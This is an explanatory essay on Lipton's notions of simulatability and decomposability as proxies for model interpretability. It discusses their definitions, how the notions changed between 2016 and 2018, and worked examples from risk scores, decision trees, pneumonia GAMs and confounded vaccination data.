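# Simulatability and decomposability as proxies for the interpretability of machine-learning models

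## What Lipton meant by simulatability and decomposability

Simulatability and decomposability describe two ways a person might understand a machine-learning model. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp it as a whole and work through its calculations from input to output. It is decomposable if every part of it has an intuitive explanation. Both notions come from Zachary Lipton's 2016 workshop paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Researchers have since treated them as measurable proxies for interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model, although Lipton proposed no way of measuring either.

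### Supervised models and what accuracy leaves out

Lipton considered only supervised learning, in which a training algorithm uses many examples of inputs paired with correct outputs to produce a model that can predict the output for a new input. For example, the input might be a CT scan and the output the probability that the scan shows a cancerous tumour. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it computes an output from an input.

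Three types of model come up often in this debate. A linear model multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with a prediction at the end of every branch. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units, each combining numbers from the previous layer. Deep networks have many layers and can have billions of parameters.

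Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test data, which are examples kept out of training. Calculating this score requires only the predictions and the right answers. Lipton reasoned that anyone who also wants an interpretation presumably cares about something the score misses. For example, an employer may want a hiring algorithm to choose productive workers ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a formula to optimise. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as *less* at risk. This matched the records because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might withdraw the treatment that had made the prediction true, and the model's high accuracy on past records would not reveal this danger.

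People therefore had reasons to want interpretable models, but it was unclear what they meant by the word. Lipton complained that many papers declared their models interpretable "axiomatically", with no further argument. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition or the term was ill-defined, and reading the literature persuaded him of the latter.

Lipton had started on this question a year earlier in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a popular article for the data-science site KDnuggets. The article questioned the common claim that neural networks are black boxes while logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, is interpretable. Suppose a logistic regression with a handful of inputs diagnoses diabetes. A sentence naming the largest contributions, such as high sugar intake and a large body mass index, would explain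 the diagnosis reasonably well. Lipton doubted that any such sentence would describe the model faithfully if it had a million inputs and the evidence were spread thinly among them.

### Transparency and its three levels

In the 2016 paper, Lipton sorted existing ideas about interpretability into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works. A post-hoc explanation gives information about a trained model's output but need not describe the mechanism. It could be a sentence generated by a second model, a map of the image regions to which the output is most sensitive, or a list of similar past cases. Lipton pointed out that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc way, because they give reasons for their decisions but the process they use to explain a decision may differ from the one they used to make it. He also warned that developers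 who tune explanations to please their audience may end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

Within transparency he distinguished three levels, according to whether a person understands the entire model, its individual parts or the algorithm that trained it.

**Simulatability** applies to the entire model, and Lipton presented it as the strictest sense of transparency. A model is simulatable if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once". This means that someone with the input data and the parameters could "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the ambiguity could cover only a couple of orders of magnitude. He wrote that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters and that few would suggest a human could contemplate a thousand parameters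 at once, though he cited no experiment for either figure. By this definition, simulatability depends on the model's size, whatever its type. Lipton concluded that a linear model with enough inputs, a rule set that is too long or a tree that is too deep is "no more interpretable than deep neural networks".

Simulating a model, in Lipton's sense, means carrying out the model's own calculations. A loan officer who has seen thousands of a credit model's decisions might guess the next one quite well without having seen any of the model's weights, but that would not be simulation in his sense. Later researchers often call this kind of guessing simulation too.

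**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model "admits an intuitive explanation". Lipton equated this with what Yin Lou and colleagues had called intelligibility in 2012. For example, one question in a decision tree might pick out all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and the weights of a linear model might represent the strength of association between each input and the outcome. A person can go through such a model piece by piece without holding it all in mind. The inputs must be meaningful on their own, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Lipton also cautioned against trusting the intuitive reading of a weight, since the weight on flu vaccination, for example, can switch from positive to negative depending on which other inputs the model includes.

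**Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training algorithm. For a linear model, it is possible to prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep networks had no such guarantee, and Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand why the training methods worked. Someone can understand a training algorithm without knowing anything about the particular model it produces.

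The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has since changed. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) applies the term to models that mathematical analysis can fully explore. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) still sorted sixteen modelling methods by Lipton's three levels, but they took algorithmic transparency to mean that the path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Defined that way, it no longer concerns training and is rather close to simulatability.

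### What changed between 2016 and 2018

Lipton (2018) revised *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for the magazine *ACM Queue*, and *Communications of the ACM* also printed it, with the same definitions. The revision kept both simulatability and decomposability but changed some of the wording in ways that matter more than they may seem to.

In 2016 Lipton introduced decomposability as "a second and less strict notion" of transparency, but in 2018 he called it only a second notion. He gave no reason for the change, but the later wording is better because a model can have either property without the other. A linear model with three weights on anonymous inputs is easy to work through by hand, even though nobody can say what its parts mean. If a linear model has a thousand plainly named inputs, people can understand each part, but there are too many to work through easily.

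The definition of simulatability changed more. In 2016 Lipton used "in other words" to equate contemplating a model with stepping through its calculations. In 2018 he wrote "for example" instead, and presented stepping through the calculations as something a human should be able to do if the model is to be fully understood. A person could do twenty multiplications, add up the results and get the right answer without any sense of how the model behaves in general. Under the 2016 wording, that person has done all that simulatability requires. The 2018 wording allows that contemplating a model may take something more, though Lipton did not say what.

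He also dropped the figures of 20 and a thousand parameters, and allowed "reasonable" to range over several orders of magnitude. He observed instead that a model can be large even when a single prediction takes little work, which suggested to him two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation for one prediction. Decision trees show the difference best. A full tree that is ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one prediction uses only ten. A person can simulate this tree in a minute if only the computation for one prediction counts, but probably nobody can if the size of the model counts.

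Finally, he changed his claim that oversized simple models are no better than deep networks to say that they could be "less transparent than comparatively compact neural networks".

### Linear models against neural networks

In both versions, Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, contrary to the claim that prompted the paper. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have very many inputs and decomposability when their inputs are heavily engineered. In the 2018 article, he argued that linear models often need such engineered inputs to perform as well as neural networks, which tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs that have some meaning to a reader. He thought deep networks were clearly better for some kinds of post-hoc explanation, because they learn rich internal representations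 that people can visualise or put into words. He granted that linear models had the better record in the study of the natural world, but saw no theoretical reason why that had to be so.

The argument refutes only the claim that linear models are "strictly" more interpretable than neural networks, meaning that every linear model ranks above every network. It gives no reason to think that a person can simulate a deep network of realistic size, and a linear model with ten familiar inputs is still more simulatable and more decomposable than such a network.

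Lipton argued that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition". He wrote that researchers who claim a form of transparency for a model can show it directly, while those who rely on post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations meet it.

### From notions to proxies

Lipton did not say how to show directly that a model is simulatable. He specified no participants, task, time limit or passing mark for testing either simulatability or decomposability. He offered both as notions of transparency, and others began treating them as quantities.

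A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of the thing they care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described how researchers already evaluated interpretability through a "quantifiable proxy". Researchers would assert that some class of models was interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero weights, and then optimise within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class, and they listed the choice of proxies among the field's open problems. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, called simulatability and decomposability "established" proxies of human interpretability and credited them to Lipton. They acknowledged that no protocol existed for measuring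 either, then built a score from survey answers and optimised models for it. Their restatement of simulatability adds to Lipton's definition the condition that the person reproduces the output within a reasonable margin of error, which shifts the emphasis from doing the calculations to getting close to the answer.

A useful proxy has to rise and fall with understanding, and it has to keep doing so after people begin to optimise for it. Many kinds of measures fail to meet the second requirement, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) found evidence of both problems. They studied question-answering systems that pick out sentences to explain each answer. The systems compete on a public leaderboard, which scores those sentences against human annotations. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten real systems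 and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Across successive submissions, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings went from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. This is early evidence, because each system had only five raters. The ratings are also imperfect. Schuff and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another.

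*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which Lipton later co-authored, shows that a score for explanations can rise sharply while the explanations stay the same. The explanations highlight the important words in a text, and the score measures how much deleting those words lowers a model's confidence. The researchers wrapped a model in a detector that recognises texts with missing words and lowers the model's confidence on them. On film reviews, this raised one highlighting method's score from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words on ordinary reviews stayed the same. With the detector, even random highlighting scored 0.65, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it. The researchers gamed the score deliberately, so their result shows that gaming is possible but is little evidence of how often developers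 do it.

A score can be misleading even when nobody games it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard measures for sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a language model's internal activity into separate features. At certain settings, scores on two of the measures got worse as training went on, as if an untrained tool were better than a trained one. Chanin's requirements for a good proxy include agreement with the truth where the truth is available, similar results on repeated runs and a clear separation of better tools from worse ones. He could check agreement with the truth by building artificial data whose features he knew in advance. That check is much harder to run for simulatability and decomposability, because they depend on a person's understanding, which researchers can't set in advance.

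Interpretability still has no settled definition. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write that the formal conditions that make a model interpretable are an open question, and that proxies only partly capture the informal definitions. They propose their own formal theory to address this. Billa and colleagues used the number of non-zero weights and tree size as structural proxies, and declined to score interpretability itself because it has no universally accepted metric.

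Structural proxies of this kind are easy to optimise, and Lipton's remarks on linear models suggest how optimising them could go wrong. A developer who aimed only for a short calculation could compress a hundred familiar inputs into five engineered ones. The model would be much easier to work through by hand, but nobody would know what the five inputs meant.

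## The view that a model is understood when a person can work through it

Lipton treated simulatability as one of three levels of transparency. On a stricter view, someone understands a model if and only if they can take an input, carry out the model's calculations and arrive at its output. No large neural network meets this standard, and many people will think that makes it too strict. But the standard has advantages that looser ideas of understanding lack, and they are easiest to see when somebody has a reason to dispute a model's output.

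### Checking a risk score by hand

Lipton noted that courts already use algorithmic predictions of reoffending to help decide who goes free and who stays in custody. For example, a model that is a short points table might rate a defence lawyer's client as high risk. A defendant gets two points for each earlier conviction, three for being under 25 and two for each missed court date, and seven or more points means high risk. The client has one conviction, is 23 and has one missed date on file. The lawyer adds two, three and two to get seven, which confirms that the rating follows from the file. But she knows that the court itself cancelled the hearing on that date. Without those two points, the total is five and her client is not high risk.

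The lawyer has seen every step between the file and the rating, so nothing in the model can have affected the result without her knowledge. She did not have to trust the company that built it, or an explanation another program produced afterwards. Anyone who doubts that she understands the model can give her another defendant's file and check whether she gets the right score. Dylan Slack and colleagues have run an experiment of roughly this kind, but it is much less clear how to test for what philosophers call grasping.

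Lipton argued that if people are to contest an algorithm's decisions, an explanation has to present clear reasoning from falsifiable claims, and there has to be some way of changing the decision when a claim turns out to be false. Each line of the points table comes close to meeting this standard. The lawyer can object that her client missed no hearing, or that missed hearings should not count at all. If the court used a deep network, she could still deal with the cancelled hearing by correcting the file and running the software again to see whether the rating changed. But she would have to guess which entries were worth changing, and she could not point to the rule she objected to.

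Even here, a hand calculation shows only that the score follows from the model. It does not show whether missed hearings have much to do with reoffending. The lawyer also needs access to the table. Lipton's definition assumes that the person has the model's parameters, so a model could count as simulatable even if the company kept its table secret and no defence lawyer could do the calculation.

### Size and work per prediction

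To check one rating, the lawyer needs to follow one calculation. To find out how the model treats defendants in general, she needs to know all of it, and for some models that is a far bigger job. The difference corresponds to Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, and three models show how far apart they can come:

| Model | Total size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision tree, ten questions deep | 1,023 questions | 10 comparisons |
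| Linear model with 1,000 inputs | 1,000 weights | 1,000 multiplications and a long sum |
| Neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output | 13 parameters | 9 multiplications and a few simpler steps |

The number of questions in the tree doubles at each level, so the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. In the network, each of the three hidden units has two weights and a constant, and the output unit has three weights and a constant, so the total is 9 + 4 = 13 parameters.

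If the court used the tree, the lawyer could check her client's score in ten comparisons. With the linear model she would need a thousand multiplications, because every prediction uses every weight, though she could skip any input that is zero. But to find out whether the tree uses home address only when the defendant is young, she would have to read more than a thousand questions. Longer calculations also leave more room for mistakes. A person who gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would finish the ten comparisons without a mistake 99% of the time, but the thousand multiplications only about 37% of the time.

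The network is by far the smallest of the three and takes about as little work per prediction as the tree, although neural networks are the standard example of a black box. This supports Lipton's view that simulatability belongs to particular models, not to families of models. Belle and Papantonis (2020) made a similar point in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*. They wrote that a person could not work through a very large number of simple rules, while a neural network with no hidden layers might qualify as simulatable. Yet their table comparing model types marks simulatability as "not applicable" to multi-layer networks. The network with 13 parameters has a hidden layer, but a person can work through it with basic arithmetic if its hidden units merely replace negative numbers with zero, as many networks' units do.

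### What counts as reasonable time

Lipton allows "reasonable" time to vary by several orders of magnitude, based on the limits of human cognition, and rough arithmetic suggests that he was right about the extremes. If a multiplication on paper takes ten seconds, the linear model with 1,000 inputs takes just under three hours. A network that uses each of its billion weights once takes more than 300 years without sleep, which nobody would call reasonable.

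But several orders of magnitude is a wide range. A doctor in an emergency department may have one minute, enough for six multiplications, while an auditor with a 40-hour week has time for 14,400. The linear model is simulatable for the auditor but not for the doctor. Most models whose simulatability people would dispute probably fall in this range, so calling a model simulatable means little without saying who will work through it and for what purpose.

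The definition also has to specify what aids the person may use. Belle and Papantonis write of calculating a decision "simply by thought", which seems to exclude even pencil and paper. Lipton does not mention aids. Paper only stores intermediate results, and with a pocket calculator the person still chooses every step. A spreadsheet, however, would do all 1,000 multiplications at once, and anyone who allows a spreadsheet has no obvious reason to forbid a computer that runs the billion-weight network. Lipton's bound comes from the limits of human cognition, so it holds only if the person has to direct each step. It therefore seems sensible to allow paper and a pocket calculator but not a spreadsheet.

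### Depth limits and sparse trees

In practice, developers usually limit the size of the model and train within that limit, rather than decide how much time is reasonable. In their benchmark of the sixteen methods on 216 datasets, Billa and colleagues limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes (questions and final predictions). A full tree of depth six has 63 questions and 64 final predictions. A depth limit restricts both the total size of the tree and the number of questions needed for each prediction.

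The benchmark also included *Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, which searches for a provably optimal tree under a penalty on size. Ordinary training picks the best question at each point without looking ahead. On the 79 classification datasets, all with two categories, the method produced considerably smaller trees that predicted almost as well as the ordinary ones, but training took about a hundred times as long.

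For the 137 datasets with a numerical output, Billa and colleagues' main example of a simulatable method was symbolic regression, which searches for a formula of limited length that fits the data. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best method in the comparison, an additive model called an Explainable Boosting Machine. But it did relatively worse on larger datasets, where its formulas stayed short even though there was enough data to support longer ones. Tripling the training time on ten large datasets hardly changed its accuracy. The researchers suspect that the method's bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. If so, keeping the formulas short enough for a person to work through made them less accurate on large datasets.

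Every method in the benchmark was interpretable by design, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing a small tree over a large neural network. Billa and colleagues say that node counts place bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a tree, but they had no human participants and did not test whether people could work through the results. Their settings allowed formulas with up to 70 elements, including sines and logarithms, and few people could evaluate such a formula without a calculator.

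The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes a different design by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained a neural network with a penalty that grows with the average number of questions a decision tree needs to imitate it. The penalty measures the work per prediction rather than the tree's total size, which a node count measures. Ordinary training methods cannot use this penalty directly because it does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so a second network learns to estimate it. The resulting networks predicted much better than simple decision trees trained on the same task, but took nearly twice as long to train as an ordinary network.

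A person can work through the imitating tree, but the tree only approximates the network. According to a comment under the post, the two agree 85–90% of the time. If the court used such a network and the lawyer worked through the tree, she might get a different rating from the court's and not know whether the file was wrong or the tree had failed to match the network. The post therefore concludes that these networks are, strictly speaking, not simulatable.

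### Models that outperform people

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* also contains an objection to simulatability. A person who can step through a model and arrive at the same decisions can perform as well as the model, so a simulatable model can't be above human level. The post's example is Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that chooses a move in a game by playing out many possible continuations, partly at random, and concentrating on the moves that lead to wins. If people could run a powerful version of it in reasonable time, they could play as well as it does. They can't, so the algorithm is uninterpretable under this definition, even though programmers know exactly how it works.

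The argument as stated is flawed because people may be able to do things with a model that they can't do without it. A lawyer who uses the points table will predict reoffending exactly as well as the table does, but she might have predicted much worse without it. Finding the right number of points could take the records of 100,000 defendants, while using them takes a minute. One commenter on the post said more generally that training might find a radically simple way to model the data that nobody had thought of. The model would then be both superhuman and simulatable, although the commenter added that deep learning does not work like this.

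The objection does hold for models whose advantage comes from the amount of calculation behind each decision. Suppose a program plays out 10,000 continuations of 50 moves each before choosing a move. At ten seconds for each imagined move, a person would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, to make one move in the real game. With unlimited time and paper, the person could match the program and the objection would disappear, but the definition would no longer exclude anything. Another commenter pointed out that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run any ordinary program, and that a person with enough time and paper can do whatever a Turing machine does, including run the billion-weight network.

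The time limit therefore has to stay, even though it excludes powerful searches. Lipton could accept this. He observed that some arguments against black boxes appear to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks, and he warned that building transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care. He saw this as a reason to check that a demand for transparency is justified before giving up predictive power. Simulatability is also only one of his levels of transparency, so a search can fail that test and still be transparent in another way, because each of its steps has a plain explanation. The objection is much more damaging to the stricter position, which implies that even programmers who could write out their own search from memory do not understand it.

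### Running a model from memory

To fix this, the post divides simulatability in two. *Decision simulatability*, which is close to Lipton's notion, means that a person can step through the algorithm and arrive at the same output for any input. *Theory simulatability* means that a person can study the algorithm for a few hours, give up all access to it, and then run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Monte Carlo tree search is theory-simulatable because its rules are short enough to learn in an afternoon, but a large neural network is not, because nobody can memorise its weights. To run the network from memory, a person would have to work out how it makes decisions and find a much shorter description.

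Removing access prevents this definition from admitting every program, but it also excludes some models that people usually call interpretable. Commenters noted that nobody could reproduce a large decision tree from memory, and the post's author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. Another commenter argued that deep networks would pass if the person could keep the training data, because the person could learn the short training procedure and use it to rebuild the network. The author replied that this shows only that the training procedure is transparent, which is roughly what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency.

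One commenter suggested a formal counterpart called Kt complexity. For any data *x*, it is the smallest value of

len(*p*) + log *t*

over all programs *p* that produce *x*, where len(*p*) is the program's length in bits and *t* is its running time. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds only as much as one extra bit of program. A short, slow search therefore scores well, and a network with a billion weights scores badly unless some compact program reproduces it. This fits the distinction the post was after. But for a trained network of realistic size there is no practical way of finding the best program, and the measure does not depend on what any actual person could learn in an afternoon.

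The original definition comes closer to describing an experiment. Researchers could fix the study period, take away the source, hand out new inputs and count how often people's answers match the algorithm's. They could not wait 35 weeks for each answer from a powerful search, so they would have to test a smaller version, such as noughts and crosses with twenty continuations per move. They would also have to supply the random numbers, because a person could otherwise follow the procedure correctly and still choose a different move. The author said in the comments that the definition was not meant to be precise, and the post does not specify the length of study or the passing mark.

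Those details could be settled by convention, but it is harder to keep the test from measuring memory. Someone could memorize the small network's 13 parameters and reproduce every output without knowing what any parameter was for.

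## The view that a model is understood when each of its parts can be explained

On the decomposability view, someone understands a model when they can explain each of its parts, even if they could never work through the whole model. A person who has memorised a network's parameters without knowing what any of them is for does not meet this standard. The case for this view comes from how people understand other large things. Probably nobody understands every system in an airliner, but a mechanic who knows what a fuel pump does can find a broken one and replace it without knowing how the radar works.

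Suppose the court's points table had 300 lines instead of three. The defence lawyer could not hold it in mind, but she could still find the line that adds two points for a missed court date, explain what it does and argue that it should go. If the court agreed, it could delete that line and leave the other 299 alone. Size matters much less for decomposability than for simulatability, and a person who understands only one part can still correct that part. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) uses the term "modularity" for a similar property, which lets people reason about parts of a model independently. It describes modular models as harder to understand than simulatable ones, but still useful for finding out what relationships they have learned.

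### What counts as a part

In a decision tree, a part is one question, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. The question may be plain, but a reader also needs to know the path leading to it to understand its effect on the prediction. If it comes below a question about age, it may apply only to patients over 65, and the same question on another branch may lead to quite different predictions.

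In a linear model, each part is a weight. If the weight on missed court dates is 2, each missed date adds two to the score, whatever else is in the defendant's file. This makes a weight easier to read in isolation than a question in a tree, but it also restricts the relationships the model can represent. With a single weight on age, going from 20 to 30 changes the score as much as going from 70 to 80.

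A generalized additive model (GAM) removes this restriction by giving each input a curve instead of a weight. With *k* inputs, its formula is

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability. β₀ is a constant, each *f* is a curve that training fits to the data, and g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The philosopher Tim Räz explains in *ML interpretability* (2024) that people can study the curves one at a time because the effect of changing one input alone does not depend on the values of the others.

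For probabilities, this holds only on the converted scale, usually the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a curve adds one point to a patient's score. If the score was −2, the risk rises from 12% to 27%, but if it was 0, the risk rises from 50% to 73%. The curve shows exactly how much the input adds to the score, but the input's effect on the risk also depends on the patient's other inputs.

### A fault that doctors could see

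The best-known evidence for decomposability is the pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues tell its history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

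A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers were sure that the networks had learned this too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead, where correcting the fault meant changing one weight.

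Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. A reader can view each of these terms as a heat map. The model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the GAM was about as accurate as those networks.

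The graph for asthma showed lower risk, a fault the original project had already found. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. These two graphs are better evidence for decomposability than the asthma graph, because anyone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have tested a neural network by running it twice on the same patient, with and without asthma. With the GAM, a doctor could go through all 56 graphs and find faults that nobody had suspected.

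The repair was also simple. Caruana and colleagues had shifted every graph so that its average contribution across the training patients was zero, so they could delete one without pushing predictions up or down overall. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, later built a tool for editing GAMs and used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma. They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, and raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. In their sample of 5,000 patients, this second edit affected 28 people and made two more predictions wrong. Accuracy fell by only 0.0004, which a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly have noticed.

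However, doctors could see that the asthma graph was wrong only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They would probably have overlooked a faulty curve that matched their expectations. They also could not get the right value from the graph, because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so the data contained little about what happens without it. Wang and colleagues gave these patients an average risk, but acknowledged that the true risk might be higher. Editing one graph also leaves the others unchanged, so a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still get a lower score because of the lung disease.

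People who understand a part of a model can discuss it precisely and still disagree about whether it is faulty. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicted whether applicants would repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of the five raised the scores anyway, including one who did not want to penalize people for having no debt.

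Caruana and colleagues also trained a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so nobody could work through it in Lipton's sense. They ranked the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk instead of presenting the whole model. One high-risk patient's largest contributions came from frequent hospital stays, and another's came from drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. These rankings explain individual predictions well, but they are less likely to reveal hidden faults than reading all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model. A reader who sees only the largest terms for a few patients could easily miss a faulty curve that affects others.

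### Inputs that people can recognise

Lipton required the inputs themselves to be interpretable, because people can't understand even the simplest curve if they don't know what its input is. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) distinguishes readable inputs from understandable ones. A readable input has a familiar name, such as "Age" instead of "x12", while an understandable one refers to something in the real world that users can reason about. The logarithm of humidity is readable but probably not understandable to most people. Developers can make an input readable by renaming it, but they may have to choose a different input to get an understandable one.

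An input's familiar name can also mislead. The pneumonia data included an input called heart rate, and its curve had a strange flat stretch between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The data used zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or had not been measured. A reader could not explain the curve without knowing how hospitals had recorded the input.

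Lipton claimed that linear models often need engineered inputs to compete with networks that take raw ones, citing his own work on patient records with David Kale and Randall Wetzel. Their linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which process data in sequence, only by giving up decomposability. But raw inputs satisfy only part of the definition, because a network's weights and calculations also need explanations.

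Raw inputs are not always meaningful, either. Suppose two decision trees recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. One uses five engineered inputs that a person can picture: the digit's width, its height, its number of corners, and the average brightness of the image and of the digit's outline. It first tests whether the digit is narrower than 7.5 pixels, in which case the digit is probably a 1. Further down, it uses the number of corners to tell a 4 from a 7. The other tree uses the brightness of each of the 784 pixels, and nobody can easily say why it tests one pixel and not its neighbour.

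With three levels of questions, the tree with recognisable inputs classifies 33% of its training images correctly, while the pixel tree classifies 50% correctly. (A tree this small has only eight endings, so it can predict at most eight of the ten digits.) The tree with recognisable inputs needs ten levels to reach about 50%. This small exercise used five hand-picked inputs, and better ones might close the gap. But here the engineered inputs are meaningful and the raw inputs are obscure, which reverses Lipton's pattern. Decomposability depends on whether people recognise what an input measures, however much it has been processed.

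In a linear model of the same digits, each pixel has a weight, and a single weight means almost nothing to a reader. But if someone arranges the weights for the digit 0 in the shape of the image and colours them by value, they form a rough ring. The weights then have an intuitive explanation as a set, but Lipton's definition requires an explanation for every parameter, so the model fails it. Most people would still say that the picture helps them understand the model.

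Accuracy and recognisable inputs seem to conflict less when records already consist of a moderate number of meaningful inputs. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites Caruana and colleagues' finding that GAMs with pairs of inputs are competitive with random forests and neural networks on such data. In the 1990s, medical experts divided age into ten bands to help logistic regression and other methods that could not handle continuous inputs. When Caruana and colleagues gave their GAM inputs that experts had banded in this way, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The model did better with the original numbers because its curves could follow changes within a band.

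### Weights that change sign

Familiar inputs and simple weights can still produce a misleading explanation. Some invented data show how the weight on flu vaccination, Lipton's example, can change sign when a model also includes old age. Suppose there are 1,000 old people, most of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, most of them unvaccinated:

| Group | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
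|---|---|---|
| Old | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Young | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

In both age groups, vaccinated people catch flu less often. But if vaccination is the only input, a linear model compares 16.4% with 9.2% and gives vaccination a weight of +7.2 percentage points. With an input for old age as well, the best-fitting linear model is

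predicted risk = 4.8 + 22 × old − 6 × vaccinated

in percentage points, where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight on vaccination is now −6. This is halfway between the 10-point drop among old people and the 2-point drop among young people, so it describes neither group correctly. For a vaccinated young person, the formula even gives a risk of −1.2%.

The difference between the two weights comes entirely from age. Old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.6, and being old adds 22 points of risk. When the model leaves out age, the weight on vaccination also includes 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 points due to age, which changes it from −6 to 7.2.

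Räz agrees that this sensitivity is a problem, but thinks it affects understanding *with* a model, which means using the model to learn about the world, rather than understanding *of* a model, which means knowing what the model does. Someone who reads the weight of +7.2 knows exactly how the model without age treats vaccination, regardless of what vaccines actually do. Adding age produces a different model with a different weight, but the description of the old model remains true.

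The pneumonia case supports this distinction. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests that if the model were retrained with an input for early treatment, asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues likewise warn that their curves would change if they added or removed inputs. The asthma curve was therefore as unstable as the weight on vaccination, and it was misleading about asthma. But it correctly described how the model scored asthma patients, which doctors needed to know before using the model to decide who went home.

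Räz's reply may not rescue decomposability. If an explanation only has to state what a weight does to the output, every linear model is decomposable, even one with anonymous inputs, since anyone can say that x12 adds 7.2 points. Lipton excluded models with anonymous inputs, so he must have wanted more. He reads a weight as the strength of an association, which is a claim about the data as well as the model. The weight of +7.2 can be explained this way too, because vaccinated people in the data did have more flu. But many readers would take it to mean that vaccination causes flu. The right explanation is that vaccination partly stands in for old age, and nobody could discover this from a model that leaves age out.

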